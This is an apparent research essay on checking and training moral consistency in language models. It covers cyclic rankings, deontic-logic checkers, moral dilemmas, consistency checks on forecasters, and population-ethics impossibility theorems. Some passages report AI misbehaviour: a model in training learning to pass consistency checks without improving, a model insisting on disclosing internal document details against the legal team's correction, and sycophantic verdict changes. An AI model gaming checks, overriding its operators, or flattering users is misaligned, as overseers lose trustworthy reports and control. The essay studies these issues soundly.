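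Chawla and colleagues asked whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain such results. If it could, a model that tends to choose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of this pattern were larger than chance would produce. They persisted when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed.

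Their alternative is that a model draws on several rankings. They fitted this formula to the answers:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that come from ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of person $i$ in that ranking, and $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. With probability $\alpha_k$ the model chooses at random with equal odds, regardless of the scores. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if all answers come from a single ranking and rises as the shares become more equal.

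On the Moral Machine, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human answers. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the 59% component. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did.

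The multiple moral rankings in these models may not reflect several moral outlooks. DeepSeek-R1 14B also appeared to have about three rankings when it compared the populations of US cities, which have only one correct order. Denver, the 19th largest city, came 3rd in two of these rankings and 41st in the main one. Some of the moral rankings may come from similar confusion, and Chawla and colleagues have no independent check on what their components mean.

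Better prediction also doesn't show that a mixture is the whole explanation. Gemma 4 31B violated the condition on the Moral Machine by more than would be expected by chance, yet the fit gave it only one ranking. The formula is also a special case of the general random utility model, which didn't fit 47 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets. No mixture of any number of rankings gives the exact probabilities for those 47 sets, although the two experiments used different language models.

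A developer who wants to train against cycles has to decide whether a mixture is acceptable. Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that a model judges A worse than B. No ranking can contain all three verdicts of a cycle, so for any mix of rankings $P_{AB}+P_{BC}+P_{CA}$ is at most 2. This suggests a penalty that needs no labels:

$$\max\big(0,\; P_{AB}+P_{BC}+P_{CA}-2\big)$$

A firm cycle receives a penalty of 1, while the even mix of the three repaired rankings sums to exactly 2 and receives none. A developer who insists on a single ranking would penalize that mix too. Training would then have to favour one of the three rankings, although the penalty gives no reason to prefer it over the others.

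Andrews proposes label-free penalties, based on theorems from decision theory, for probability judgments, purchases and investments. When a penalty reaches zero, the theorem behind it guarantees that some well-defined objective could account for the model's answers. But the theorem doesn't restrict the objective, which Andrews warns could be terrible. Andrews adds that it is still contested whether larger models' preferences become more coherent without such penalties.

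### The challenge to transitivity

A penalty for cycles makes sense only if correct moral verdicts don't form cycles. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that they sometimes do. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes an example from Rachels in which one person undergoes one of 26 experiences:

- A: 1 year of excruciating agony
- B: 100 years of slightly less intense pain
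- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B
- and so on, down to Z: $10^{50}$ years of mild pain

At each step the pain becomes slightly milder and lasts a hundred times longer, so each experience seems worse than the one before. If "worse than" is transitive, Z must be worse than A. But many people judge A to be worse, because no amount of mild pain seems as bad as a year of agony.

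A test that only looks at groups of three would catch this. B is worse than A but Z isn't, so somewhere in the sequence an experience K that is worse than A must be followed by an experience L that isn't. Then K is worse than A, A is worse than L, and L is worse than K.

In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin (2014) contrasts two views of what makes outcomes good or bad. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We could then in principle place all outcomes on one scale, and transitivity would follow. On the Essentially Comparative View, how good an outcome is depends partly on the alternative it is compared with. Duration could matter most when we compare two pains of similar intensity, and intensity could matter most when we compare agony with mild pain. The idea that quality can trump quantity has wide appeal. A review of Temkin's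 book *Rethinking the Good* (2012) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his example that it would be worse for fifty people to have a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold.

One reply is to accept that Z is worse than A. The universe is only about $10^{10}$ years old, so perhaps we shouldn't trust our intuitions about $10^{50}$ years of anything. Another reply is to reject one of the steps and say that, at some point, a slightly milder pain is no longer worse, however long it lasts. But then a tiny difference in intensity would outweigh any difference in duration. Some philosophers soften this by comparing the sequence to removing grains from a heap, where it is vague which grain makes the difference. Temkin and Rachels think the sequence of pains differs from the heap in important ways.

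Other replies defend transitivity more directly. Many philosophers think it is part of what "better than" means, so that someone who denies it is no longer talking about betterness. Versions of the argument that mix good and bad experiences also lead to the conclusion that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which looks like a reason to reject this whole style of argument. Pummer denies that spectrum arguments give strong reason to abandon transitivity. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* adds that there are several ways to decide which option in a spectrum is best, whether or not one accepts transitivity.

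The case for transitivity seems stronger, but the money pump doesn't settle the debate. At most it shows that acting on cyclic preferences is unwise, and someone could accept that while still thinking that the outcomes themselves form a cycle, each better than the next. A penalty for cycles rules out that position before training starts. The choice between the other replies then depends on the model's confidence. As with the pond and the donation, training will tend to change whichever verdict the model is least confident in, whether that is one of the intermediate steps or the judgment that agony is worse than mild pain.

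Few of the cycles in these experiments look like Temkin's cases, for which there is an explanation of why different considerations decide different comparisons. The cycle among the interruption, the insult and the general's remark persisted when the presentation order changed, so it may have such an explanation, but nobody has offered one yet.

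## Logical consistency among verdicts and principles

Transitivity applies only to comparisons between acts. Models also label acts permissible, obligatory or wrong, and give principles as reasons. A checker, a program that looks for conflicts among a model's statements, can compare these too. Some of its rules come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, where $OA$ means "A is obligatory" and $PA$ means "A is permissible".

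| Rule | Two statements that break it |
|---|---|
| An act is not both permissible and impermissible | "The landlord may keep the £200." / "It is impermissible for the landlord to keep the £200." |
| An obligatory act is permissible: $OA \rightarrow PA$ | "The waiter must return the note." / "The waiter is not allowed to return the note." |
| A stated principle matches the verdicts it implies | "Keeping money received by mistake is always wrong." / "The landlord did nothing wrong." |
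| Like cases get like verdicts | "I may keep an overpayment." / "My landlord may not, though his situation is just like mine." |

The rules about permission and obligation depend only on what those words mean. To compare a principle with a verdict, the checker also needs a description of the case (here, that the landlord received the money by mistake). If these conflict, the model can restore consistency by giving up the principle, the verdict or the description.

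Philosophers call the demand for like verdicts on like cases universalizability. Anyone who judges two acts differently must be able to point to a general difference between them, and "this one is mine" doesn't count. A checker can swap the people in a case, and if the verdict changes, ask for the reason and try it on other cases. Suppose the model excuses the landlord because the tenant should have checked the bill. The waiter's customer should have checked his banknote too, so the model has to excuse the waiter, find a further difference or withdraw the reason. This can expose an excuse made up for one case, but it can't show that a reason is good. (R. M. Hare's fanatic, who would accept persecution himself if he belonged to the group he persecutes, passes the test.)

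### How well models follow the rules

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on inferences of this kind. Most did poorly at inferring that an obligatory act is permissible, yet tended to accept the logically equivalent inference that an impermissible act is not obligatory. The wording explains part of this difference. GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" because it interpreted "can choose to" as meaning that the matter was optional. That is a reasonable reading of the English, but a checker that translates the phrase as $PA$ would report an error.

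Standard deontic logic also validates some inferences that few people would make. For example, "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie" in this logic. A checker built on it would penalize a model that accepts the first sentence and rejects the second. Ozeki and colleagues followed intuition and counted the inference as invalid, though the models they tested tended to accept it.

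The models were good at applying a rule to a case that it covers, but they had trouble with negation. If first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, it doesn't follow that Mia needn't submit any, since another rule may require it. On the problems about obligation and permission, GPT-4o was also right less often when the sentences contradicted common sense, for instance by denying that parents must care for their children (72%, compared with 94% when the sentences fitted common sense). This is a reason to use a program, rather than another language model, to check whether two moral statements conflict.

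### From free text to formulas

Most answers to moral questions are paragraphs, so someone has to turn them into formulas before a program can compare them. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, did this for three small models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They wanted to know whether a model stays consistent within one school of moral thought. They chose deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism, which judges them by their results, and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. They proceeded as follows:

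1. They wrote four scenarios around three moral tensions. For truth against consequences, someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. For fairness against efficiency, a manager divides a library budget between busy and small branches. For emotion against cold reasoning, a hospital director funds palliative care for 10 children instead of screening that would save 50 adults a year, and a manager decides whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.
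2. For each scenario and school they wrote three questions in that school's vocabulary, without naming the school. Each model answered all 36 prompts, which gave 108 answers.
3. Human annotators and software agents based on Google's Gemini listed the claims in each answer and gave each claim a symbol.
4. They rewrote the answer as formulas in modal logic, which adds symbols for what is necessary ($\Box$) and possible ($\Diamond$). In its deontic version it also has symbols for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden ($F$).
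5. They compared the three answers for each scenario and school in pairs and recorded the share of pairs that conflicted.

In one answer about the mother, GPT-OSS wrote that a strict Kantian ethic would condemn any lie. In another, it wrote that Kantian ethics can make an exception for patients who lack capacity, because of the duty to preserve their dignity. Write $K$ for "Kantian ethics applies", $L$ for the lie, $D$ for the patient's diminished autonomy and $R$ for preserving her dignity. In simplified form, the two claims become

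$$K \rightarrow F(L) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(K \land D \land O(R)\big) \rightarrow P(L)$$

If $K$, $D$ and $O(R)$ all hold, the lie is both forbidden and permissible, so the pair counted as a contradiction.

Nokhiz and colleagues report their results as proportions. With three models and three pairs each, these correspond to the following numbers of conflicting pairs out of nine:

| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
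|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to the mother | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital budget | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing the employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from the top row, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted. Llama accounted for 10 of these, GPT-OSS for 5 and Mistral for 4.

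### Why the rate is so high

None of the five recent models that Madur tested had a flip rate above 10% on reworded pairs. All five are far stronger than the models Nokhiz and colleagues used, which may explain some of the gap with their 78%. The two experiments also measure different things.

One prompt about the mother contains the objection that lying to her violates the duty to tell the truth. Another contains the objection that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both objections are followed by "Is this morally correct?", which refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. The prompts are therefore not paraphrases, and a person with a settled view would answer these two differently.

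Long answers can also conflict in more ways than a single "yes" or "no". The annotators turned the two GPT-OSS answers quoted above into 11 and 7 formulas, so 77 pairs could conflict. A model trained to lower this rate might learn to write shorter answers.

Much of the rest comes from the translation. Llama's three answers about the mother said that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, on weighing honesty against harm, and on motivations and the mother's needs. The annotators rendered "depends on" as "if and only if". The first two answers then contain

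$$M \leftrightarrow B \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \leftrightarrow O(W)$$

where $M$ is the choice's being correct, $B$ is its resting on motivations and consequences, and $W$ is the weighing, together with a look at long-term effects. These formulas don't contradict each other, since both hold if $M$, $B$ and $O(W)$ are all true. Nokhiz and colleagues counted them as a conflict because they amount to different definitions of correctness. But someone who says that a decision depends on one thing, and later that it depends on another, has usually just mentioned two factors.

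All three of Llama's conflicts in this scenario are of this kind. Both of GPT-OSS's conflicts are between a strict rule and an exception, and the model attributed the strict rule to a school of thought without endorsing it. GPT-OSS's own verdict favored the lie in all three answers, so a test that recorded only its verdicts would probably have found no flips. Together, these are five of the seven conflicts behind the 78%.

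The method can also miss real changes in a model's position. On the deontological version of the library question, two of Llama's answers favored the busy branches and the third favored even distribution. The table shows no conflict there, presumably because two policies can both be "justifiable". Some of the conflicts the method did find look genuine. In one answer Llama wrote that funding the children's palliative care disregards the value of human life, and in another that it respects the children's dignity and worth.

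Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the translation can lose hedges and nuance, and that their prompts may contain unintended cues. Each model answered each prompt only once, so it is unclear how often its answers to the same prompt would have conflicted.

### Obligations that conflict

In another answer, GPT-OSS wrote that a rule to always tell the truth would conflict with the principle of protecting the mother from distress. The annotators recorded this as a logical contradiction, meaning that something impossible follows if both duties hold. Some philosophers would say that both duties do hold and the situation is simply hard.

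Bernard Williams defended this view in 1965. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) illustrates it with Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a distant gym, both at 7pm. She ought to keep each promise but can't keep both. For Williams, such conflicts come from the facts and not from logic, since we can imagine circumstances in which she could keep both. Williams contrasts this with a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to hunt foxes, and who couldn't follow both principles in any conceivable world.

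Williams treats Agamemnon's case the same way as Mary's. A seer has told Agamemnon that he must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Williams describes him as having two separate duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing, that he cannot both fulfill in the circumstances. This avoids saying that he both ought and ought not to kill her, which would seem to be a contradiction.

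A checker can still derive a contradiction from Mary's promises. Let $A$ be meeting the friend at the airport and $B$ meeting the friend at the gym:

1. She ought to do each: $OA$ and $OB$.
2. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both: $O(A \land B)$. This is the agglomeration principle.
3. She can't do both, and "ought" implies "can", so $\neg O(A \land B)$.

Williams rejects agglomeration. He argues that someone in Mary's position thinks that she ought to do each of the two things, but not that she ought to do both.

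Beirlaen agrees with Williams about conflicts but thinks that dropping agglomeration altogether goes too far. Suppose that the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and that Smith, as a pacifist, ought not to fight. It should follow that he ought to perform alternative service, but proving this requires combining the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore allows agglomeration only when the person can fulfill both obligations. This gives the right result for Smith and no contradiction for Mary, but the checker now needs information about what is possible in each case.

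There is another route to a contradiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out. Suppose that whatever an obligatory act makes unavoidable is obligatory too. If Mary goes to the gym, she is bound to miss her friend at the airport, so she ought to miss that friend, as well as ought to meet them. This violates $OA \rightarrow \neg O\neg A$, which follows from the rule that obligatory acts are permissible, given that permissible acts are those that are not forbidden. A checker that adds this assumption to the rules in the first table would reject every dilemma, whatever it does about agglomeration. To avoid this, it could extend obligations only to what an act logically implies. (It is distance, not logic, that keeps Mary from being in both places.)

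Ruth Barcan Marcus also thought that dilemmas are real, but she denied that they make a moral code inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defense attorney must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. These duties often clash, but they wouldn't in a world where clients never lie under oath, so the attorney's code is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't help an attorney who faces the conflict.

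Marcus's definition would also make a very weak training signal. The rules "return every overpayment" and "never return money to a tenant" conflict whenever a tenant overpays, but they pass her test because people could obey both in a world where tenants never overpay.

### What a strict checker would penalize

If Williams is right, a model describes Mary's situation correctly when it says that she ought to keep each promise but can't keep both. A strict checker would penalize this answer, and training would push the model to deny one of the obligations. The model might then stop telling people in Mary's position that they have let somebody down.

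Defenders of dilemmas often appeal to guilt. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Whichever he chooses, guilt about the other seems appropriate, and defenders argue that guilt is appropriate only if he has done something wrong. Opponents reply that the fitting emotion may be regret, which doesn't imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. People can also owe an apology without having acted wrongly, as when they break a trivial promise for a good reason. So even a developer who rejects dilemmas shouldn't let the checker treat "apologize to your other friend" as an admission that Mary acted wrongly.

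Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule out genuine dilemmas, partly because a theory that requires incompatible actions gives no guidance. The hardest case for this view is Sophie, in William Styron's novel, who must choose which of her two children a Nazi guard will kill, or lose both. Opponents of dilemmas can say that she is required to save one or the other, $O(A \lor B)$, rather than required to save each, $OA$ and $OB$. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) argues similarly that when we choose among equally needy people, none of whom has a particular claim on our help, we do not wrong those we leave out. On this view, the checker is right to object to holding both $OA$ and $OB$, and the model should replace them with $O(A \lor B)$.

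Choosing the axioms therefore means taking a side in an unresolved philosophical dispute before training starts. Distinguishing between not knowing which of two duties prevails and thinking that neither does would reduce this problem, and both sides accept that distinction. A model that says it can't tell what Sartre's student should do is consistent with either side's logic, and a checker shouldn't record its uncertainty as two conflicting obligations.

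### Rules with exceptions

Most moral rules have exceptions, even outside dilemmas. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that one shouldn't return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. People can accept this and still say that borrowers should return what they borrow. But a checker that applies the principle to every case will find a contradiction.

Ross held that any moral rule can be overridden, or in logical terms, that moral rules are defeasible. Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions, such as "unless the owner has become dangerous". A checker that uses ordinary logic can handle Donagan's rules if someone can write out all the conditions in advance. Ross's rules need a different kind of logic, because in ordinary logic a new premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. On either reading, GPT-OSS's answers about lying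 to patients who lack capacity would be consistent.

A checker for defeasible rules needs a way to determine which consideration wins. A fixed ranking doesn't work, because preventing harm matters more than keeping a promise in some cases and less in others. A single principle can also conflict with itself. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which uses language models to translate ethical sentences into logic for the proof assistant Isabelle, includes nine such cases. In one, nobody can be benevolent to everyone because resources are scarce. The conflict is resolved by weighing reasons, by comparison with other cases, or by undercutting, in which some fact removes a reason's force instead of outweighing it. The paper makes no claim about how anyone should judge the cases, but a developer who used them for training would have to make one, because the weights determine which verdict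 counts as consistent.

Defeasible rules also let a model avoid contradictions by adding exceptions. It can say that keeping money received by mistake is wrong, except for landlords. The checker can require a general reason for the exception and test that reason on the waiter case, but the model can respond with another exception. If every case gets its own exception, the principle no longer rules anything out. A developer could penalize long lists of exceptions, but correct moral principles may be complicated, and logic doesn't determine how many exceptions are too many.

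## What an inconsistency proves and what it leaves open

As the two verdicts on the landlord showed, a model that contradicts itself about one case has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right answer. This is the strongest argument for checking consistency. Suppose a developer words each of 100 cases in two ways, asks a model whether the act is wrong or permissible, and gets different verdicts on 20 of the cases. If every case has a right verdict and the rewording doesn't change it, each of those 20 pairs contains a wrong verdict. At least 20 of the 200 verdicts are then wrong, so the model's accuracy is at most 90%.

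With two possible answers, each flipped pair also contains a right verdict. If $F$ is the share of pairs that flip, this gives

$$\frac{F}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1-\frac{F}{2}$$

A model that flips on every pair is right exactly half the time, while one that never flips can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. So if a model flips on 20 of 100 pairs and training removes all the flips, its highest possible accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, but its lowest possible accuracy falls from 10% to 0%.

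The bound applies to the verdicts the model actually gave, so it holds whether a flip came from the wording or from chance. More wordings can tighten it. If five wordings of one case split three to two, at least two of the five verdicts are wrong. Similarly, if three acts have a true ranking without ties, a cycle in the model's comparisons of them contains one or two wrong comparisons.

All this depends on there being a single right verdict. In one of the dilemmas that Libert and colleagues used, where both options are defensible, an agent for a financial service can answer a customer's question about data policies or send a link to the privacy policy. Across their scenarios, Libert and colleagues found that rewording could change how often a model chose an option by up to 99 percentage points. If both options are permissible, an agent that answers under one wording and sends the link under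 another has done nothing wrong either time. The flip shows only that the wording decided the matter, which is a bad way to decide it. (A model that calls the direct answer "wrong" under one wording and "permissible" under another has still made a mistake.)

Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that for each, inconsistency is sometimes justified and even desirable. They would let a model depart from consistency if it has a recognizable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason plain. Their argument doesn't weaken the bound, which concerns two verdicts on the same case, but it matters for training. If a model corrects a mistake halfway through a conversation, its two verdicts conflict and one of them is wrong, but penalizing the conflict would discourage the correction.

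### Testing answers that nobody can grade

Software testers have long checked programs by running them on related inputs and comparing the outputs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to models whose answers people cannot grade. Each of its rules specifies how the correct answers to related inputs must be related. For instance, if Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, its chance of surviving the group stage must be at least 50%. A model that breaks a rule has given at least one wrong answer, but the violation doesn't show which one.

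"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. These failures are rare, but each is a serious error that a beginner could recognize.

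Fluri and colleagues' test of bail decisions is closer to moral judgment. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions of each record that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one. A model that denied bail to everyone would have had no such cases. The researchers suggest the rate was low because the records contained only a few facts, so the model could apply simple rules, and they add that those rules may not be legally correct.

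A low rate of consistency violations may also mean that the search for them wasn't thorough enough. In another test, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Its predictions were very stable when the researchers paraphrased a random fact of the case, but half of its "no violation" predictions flipped when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the checking of moral advice in *Oops, Did I Just Say That?*. They asked seven models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, for suggestions on EthicsSuite, a set of realistic moral scenarios they wrote. Because it is hard and expensive for people to judge whether each suggestion is ethical, they replaced human judgment with a process of suggestion, critique and reflection that a program can check for violations. They report 109,824 unethical suggestions. The group's later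 tool, Reeq (2025), checks a model's suggestions for inconsistencies with one another.

A count of this kind is only as accurate as its inference from "inconsistent" to "unethical". If a model makes a suggestion and then, after a critique, concedes that it was unethical, the suggestion and the concession can't both be right, but the mistake may be in the concession. Libert and colleagues list sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user, among the reasons models change verdicts that should have stayed the same. To find out how often an inconsistency means that the suggestion was actually unethical, someone has to judge a sample of the suggestions by another standard.

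### From finding an error to fixing it

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make models more consistent. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Large conflicts between the forecasts for an event and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of question pairs. But large conflicts between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the model still broke a basic rule of conditional probability more than half the time.

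In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether such repairs improve accuracy. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by betting against the model. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On one set of questions, the correlation between violations of a rule about conditional probability and forecasting error was 0.92. Paleka and colleagues point out that this is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

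Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts its answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. If the model gives an event a 50% chance under one wording and 60% under another, the forecaster answers about 55%. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for these adjustments, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also note that answering 50% to every question passes several of their checks, including those for paraphrase and negation. They warn that a model in training could learn to pass the checks without getting better at forecasting.

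The correlation might make consistency useful for comparing existing models, but the experiment shows that raising consistency doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. Two conflicting forecasts of the same event can at least be averaged. The squared error of the average is never higher than the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors, though for 50% and 60% it is only 0.0025 lower. The verdicts "wrong" and "permissible" have no midpoint, so resolving a conflict between them means choosing one.

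Rankings are the clearest example of how consistent judgments can be wrong. *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats transitivity as a minimal, necessary condition for weighing moral values. Reversing all 21 comparisons in one of the paper's sets of seven acts leaves the ranking exactly as transitive as before, but it makes a completely correct ranking completely wrong. Every ranking has a reverse, and whatever the true ranking is, the accuracies of the two add up to 100%. The average accuracy over all transitive rankings is therefore 50%, the same as guessing.

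Paraphrase checks have the same symmetry. If a model's verdicts match on every pair, they still match when "wrong" and "permissible" are swapped throughout. Some methods that read verdicts from a model's internal states also have this symmetry, because they don't determine which of two directions means "true". Adding more checks of this kind doesn't distinguish the original verdicts from the swapped ones, because both pass every check.

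The bail test doesn't have this symmetry. A model that swapped every "yes" and "no" would start granting bail to people with worse records and would fail. But this is because Fluri and colleagues built in the substantive assumption that a longer criminal record never counts in favour of bail.

Two models tested by Libert and colleagues responded in nearly opposite ways to the question about data policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to answer the customer nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 held back, as instructed, 85–90% of the time. Their competence scores were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to reward a settled policy whatever its content. But such firmness can also do harm. Claude insisted on disclosing details from the internal documents even after the legal team had said that these contained errors and the customer had asked to read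 the policy online. Libert and colleagues recommend their measure for evaluation and not as a reward, because training on it might produce rigid rule-followers.

### Six conditions that cannot all hold

Even many well-chosen principles and cases may leave a developer with more than one consistent position. For example, in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that some very plausible judgments cannot all be true, but they still disagree about which to give up.

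Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, considers theories that rank populations only by how well people's lives go. A life has positive welfare if it is worth living and negative welfare if it is worse than a life with nothing good or bad in it. He shows that no theory that ranks all possible populations can meet these six conditions:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is the better population.
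- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number of people who are worse off still.
- **Limited priority:** for some number $n$, adding $n$ people with wonderful lives and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding $n+1$ people whose lives are barely worth living.
- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** it is not the case that for any population of people with wonderful lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
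- **No Sadistic Conclusion:** it is never better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** a perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

To see why they conflict, let 100 stand for a wonderful life and 1 to 4 for lives barely worth living. Suppose that a population of ten people at 100 is at least as good as any population at 4 or below, and that $n$ in the limited priority condition is also ten. (If either number has to be larger, the proof works with larger populations.) The proof compares five worlds.

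| World | Inhabitants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people at 100 and 2,010 at 3 |
| 2 | 10 people at 100 and 11 at 4 |
| 3 | 20 people at 100 and 1 at −1 |
| 4 | 20 people at 100 and 2,000 at 1 |
| 5 | 2,020 people at 2 |

1. World 2 is at least as good as World 1. Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4, who in turn are at least as good as World 1, since they are equal and have a higher average. So adding 2,010 people at 3 to the original ten is no improvement. If adding the 11 people at 4 isn't bad, World 2 is at least as good as the ten alone and so at least as good as World 1. If it is bad, the addition condition makes adding the 2,010 at least as bad.
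2. World 3 is at least as good as World 2, by limited priority.
3. World 4 is at least as good as World 3, because otherwise it would be better to add someone with negative welfare than 2,000 people with positive welfare.
4. World 5 is at least as good as World 4, because it is perfectly equal and its average is 2 instead of 1.98.
5. World 1 is better than World 5, by dominance, since nobody in World 1 is below 3.

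The five judgments form a cycle. If "at least as good as" is transitive, at least one of them is wrong, and well-known theories disagree about which.

| View | Ranking of the worlds, best first | Judgment it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism: add up everyone's welfare | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | World 2 is at least as good as World 1 |
| Maximin: compare the worst-off | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 | World 3 is at least as good as World 2 |
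| Average utilitarianism: take the mean | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 | World 4 is at least as good as World 3 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism: subtract 5 from each person's welfare, then add up | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 | World 4 is at least as good as World 3 |

Theodore Sider devised a principle that contradicts the judgment that World 5 is at least as good as World 4. Among people with positive welfare, the happiest counts fully, and each next-happiest person counts a little less. If each counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, World 4 scores about 880 and World 5 scores 20. Sider didn't endorse the principle because of what it implies about inequality. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise between the total and average views, but Arrhenius shows that it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. For example, if the population is one person with welfare 100, then on one version of Ng's view it is better to add one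 person at −1 than two people at +1.

There are also ways to keep all five judgments. Someone who thinks, like Temkin, that "better than" isn't transitive can accept the cycle. Others say that some populations can't be ranked against each other, and Arrhenius agrees that his proof fails in that case. But he doubts that anyone who cares only about welfare, and thinks it can be compared between people, has a good reason to believe that some populations can't be ranked.

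The problem arises under more than one set of conditions. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, cite a proof by Ng that uses only three: avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, not favouring inequality, and the principle that adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse. Arrhenius's later chapter, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker condition. The proofs need checking. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter versions and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem, which Arrhenius favoured. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists three responses to such results: give up a condition, become a sceptic about this part of ethics, or explain why the theorems matter less than they seem to.

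### The underdetermination argument

A checker that found these five judgments in a model would be right to report a conflict, but any of the rankings in the table would remove it. This is an instance of a general argument:

1. A consistency check rules out combinations of verdicts. It doesn't rule out any single verdict.
2. When a model's verdicts conflict, there is usually more than one way to make them consistent.
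3. A reward for consistency alone is the same for every consistent result.
4. These results disagree with one another, so at most one of them is correct throughout.
5. Therefore, if training leads to the correct result, something other than the reward for consistency must have selected it.

The claim about single verdicts has exceptions, such as a verdict that contradicts itself, and some checks contain moral content, as the bail test does. A defender of the method still has to answer the rest of the objection. The best reply is that some consistent results are easier to reach than others, even though all of them earn the same reward. A model starts with some confidence in each of its verdicts, and some ways of restoring consistency require it to give up far more of that confidence than others.

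We can put a number on this. If a model gives a verdict probability $p_i$, and $R$ is the set of verdicts that a repair reverses, let the cost of the repair be

$$\sum_{i \in R} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Suppose a model is 99% confident that World 1 is better than World 5, and 70% confident that World 2 is at least as good as World 1. The natural log-odds of these verdicts are 4.6 and 0.8, so reversing the second is the smaller change, and it leads to the total view. If the errors in different verdicts are independent, the smallest change that restores consistency is also the most probable one by the model's own estimates.

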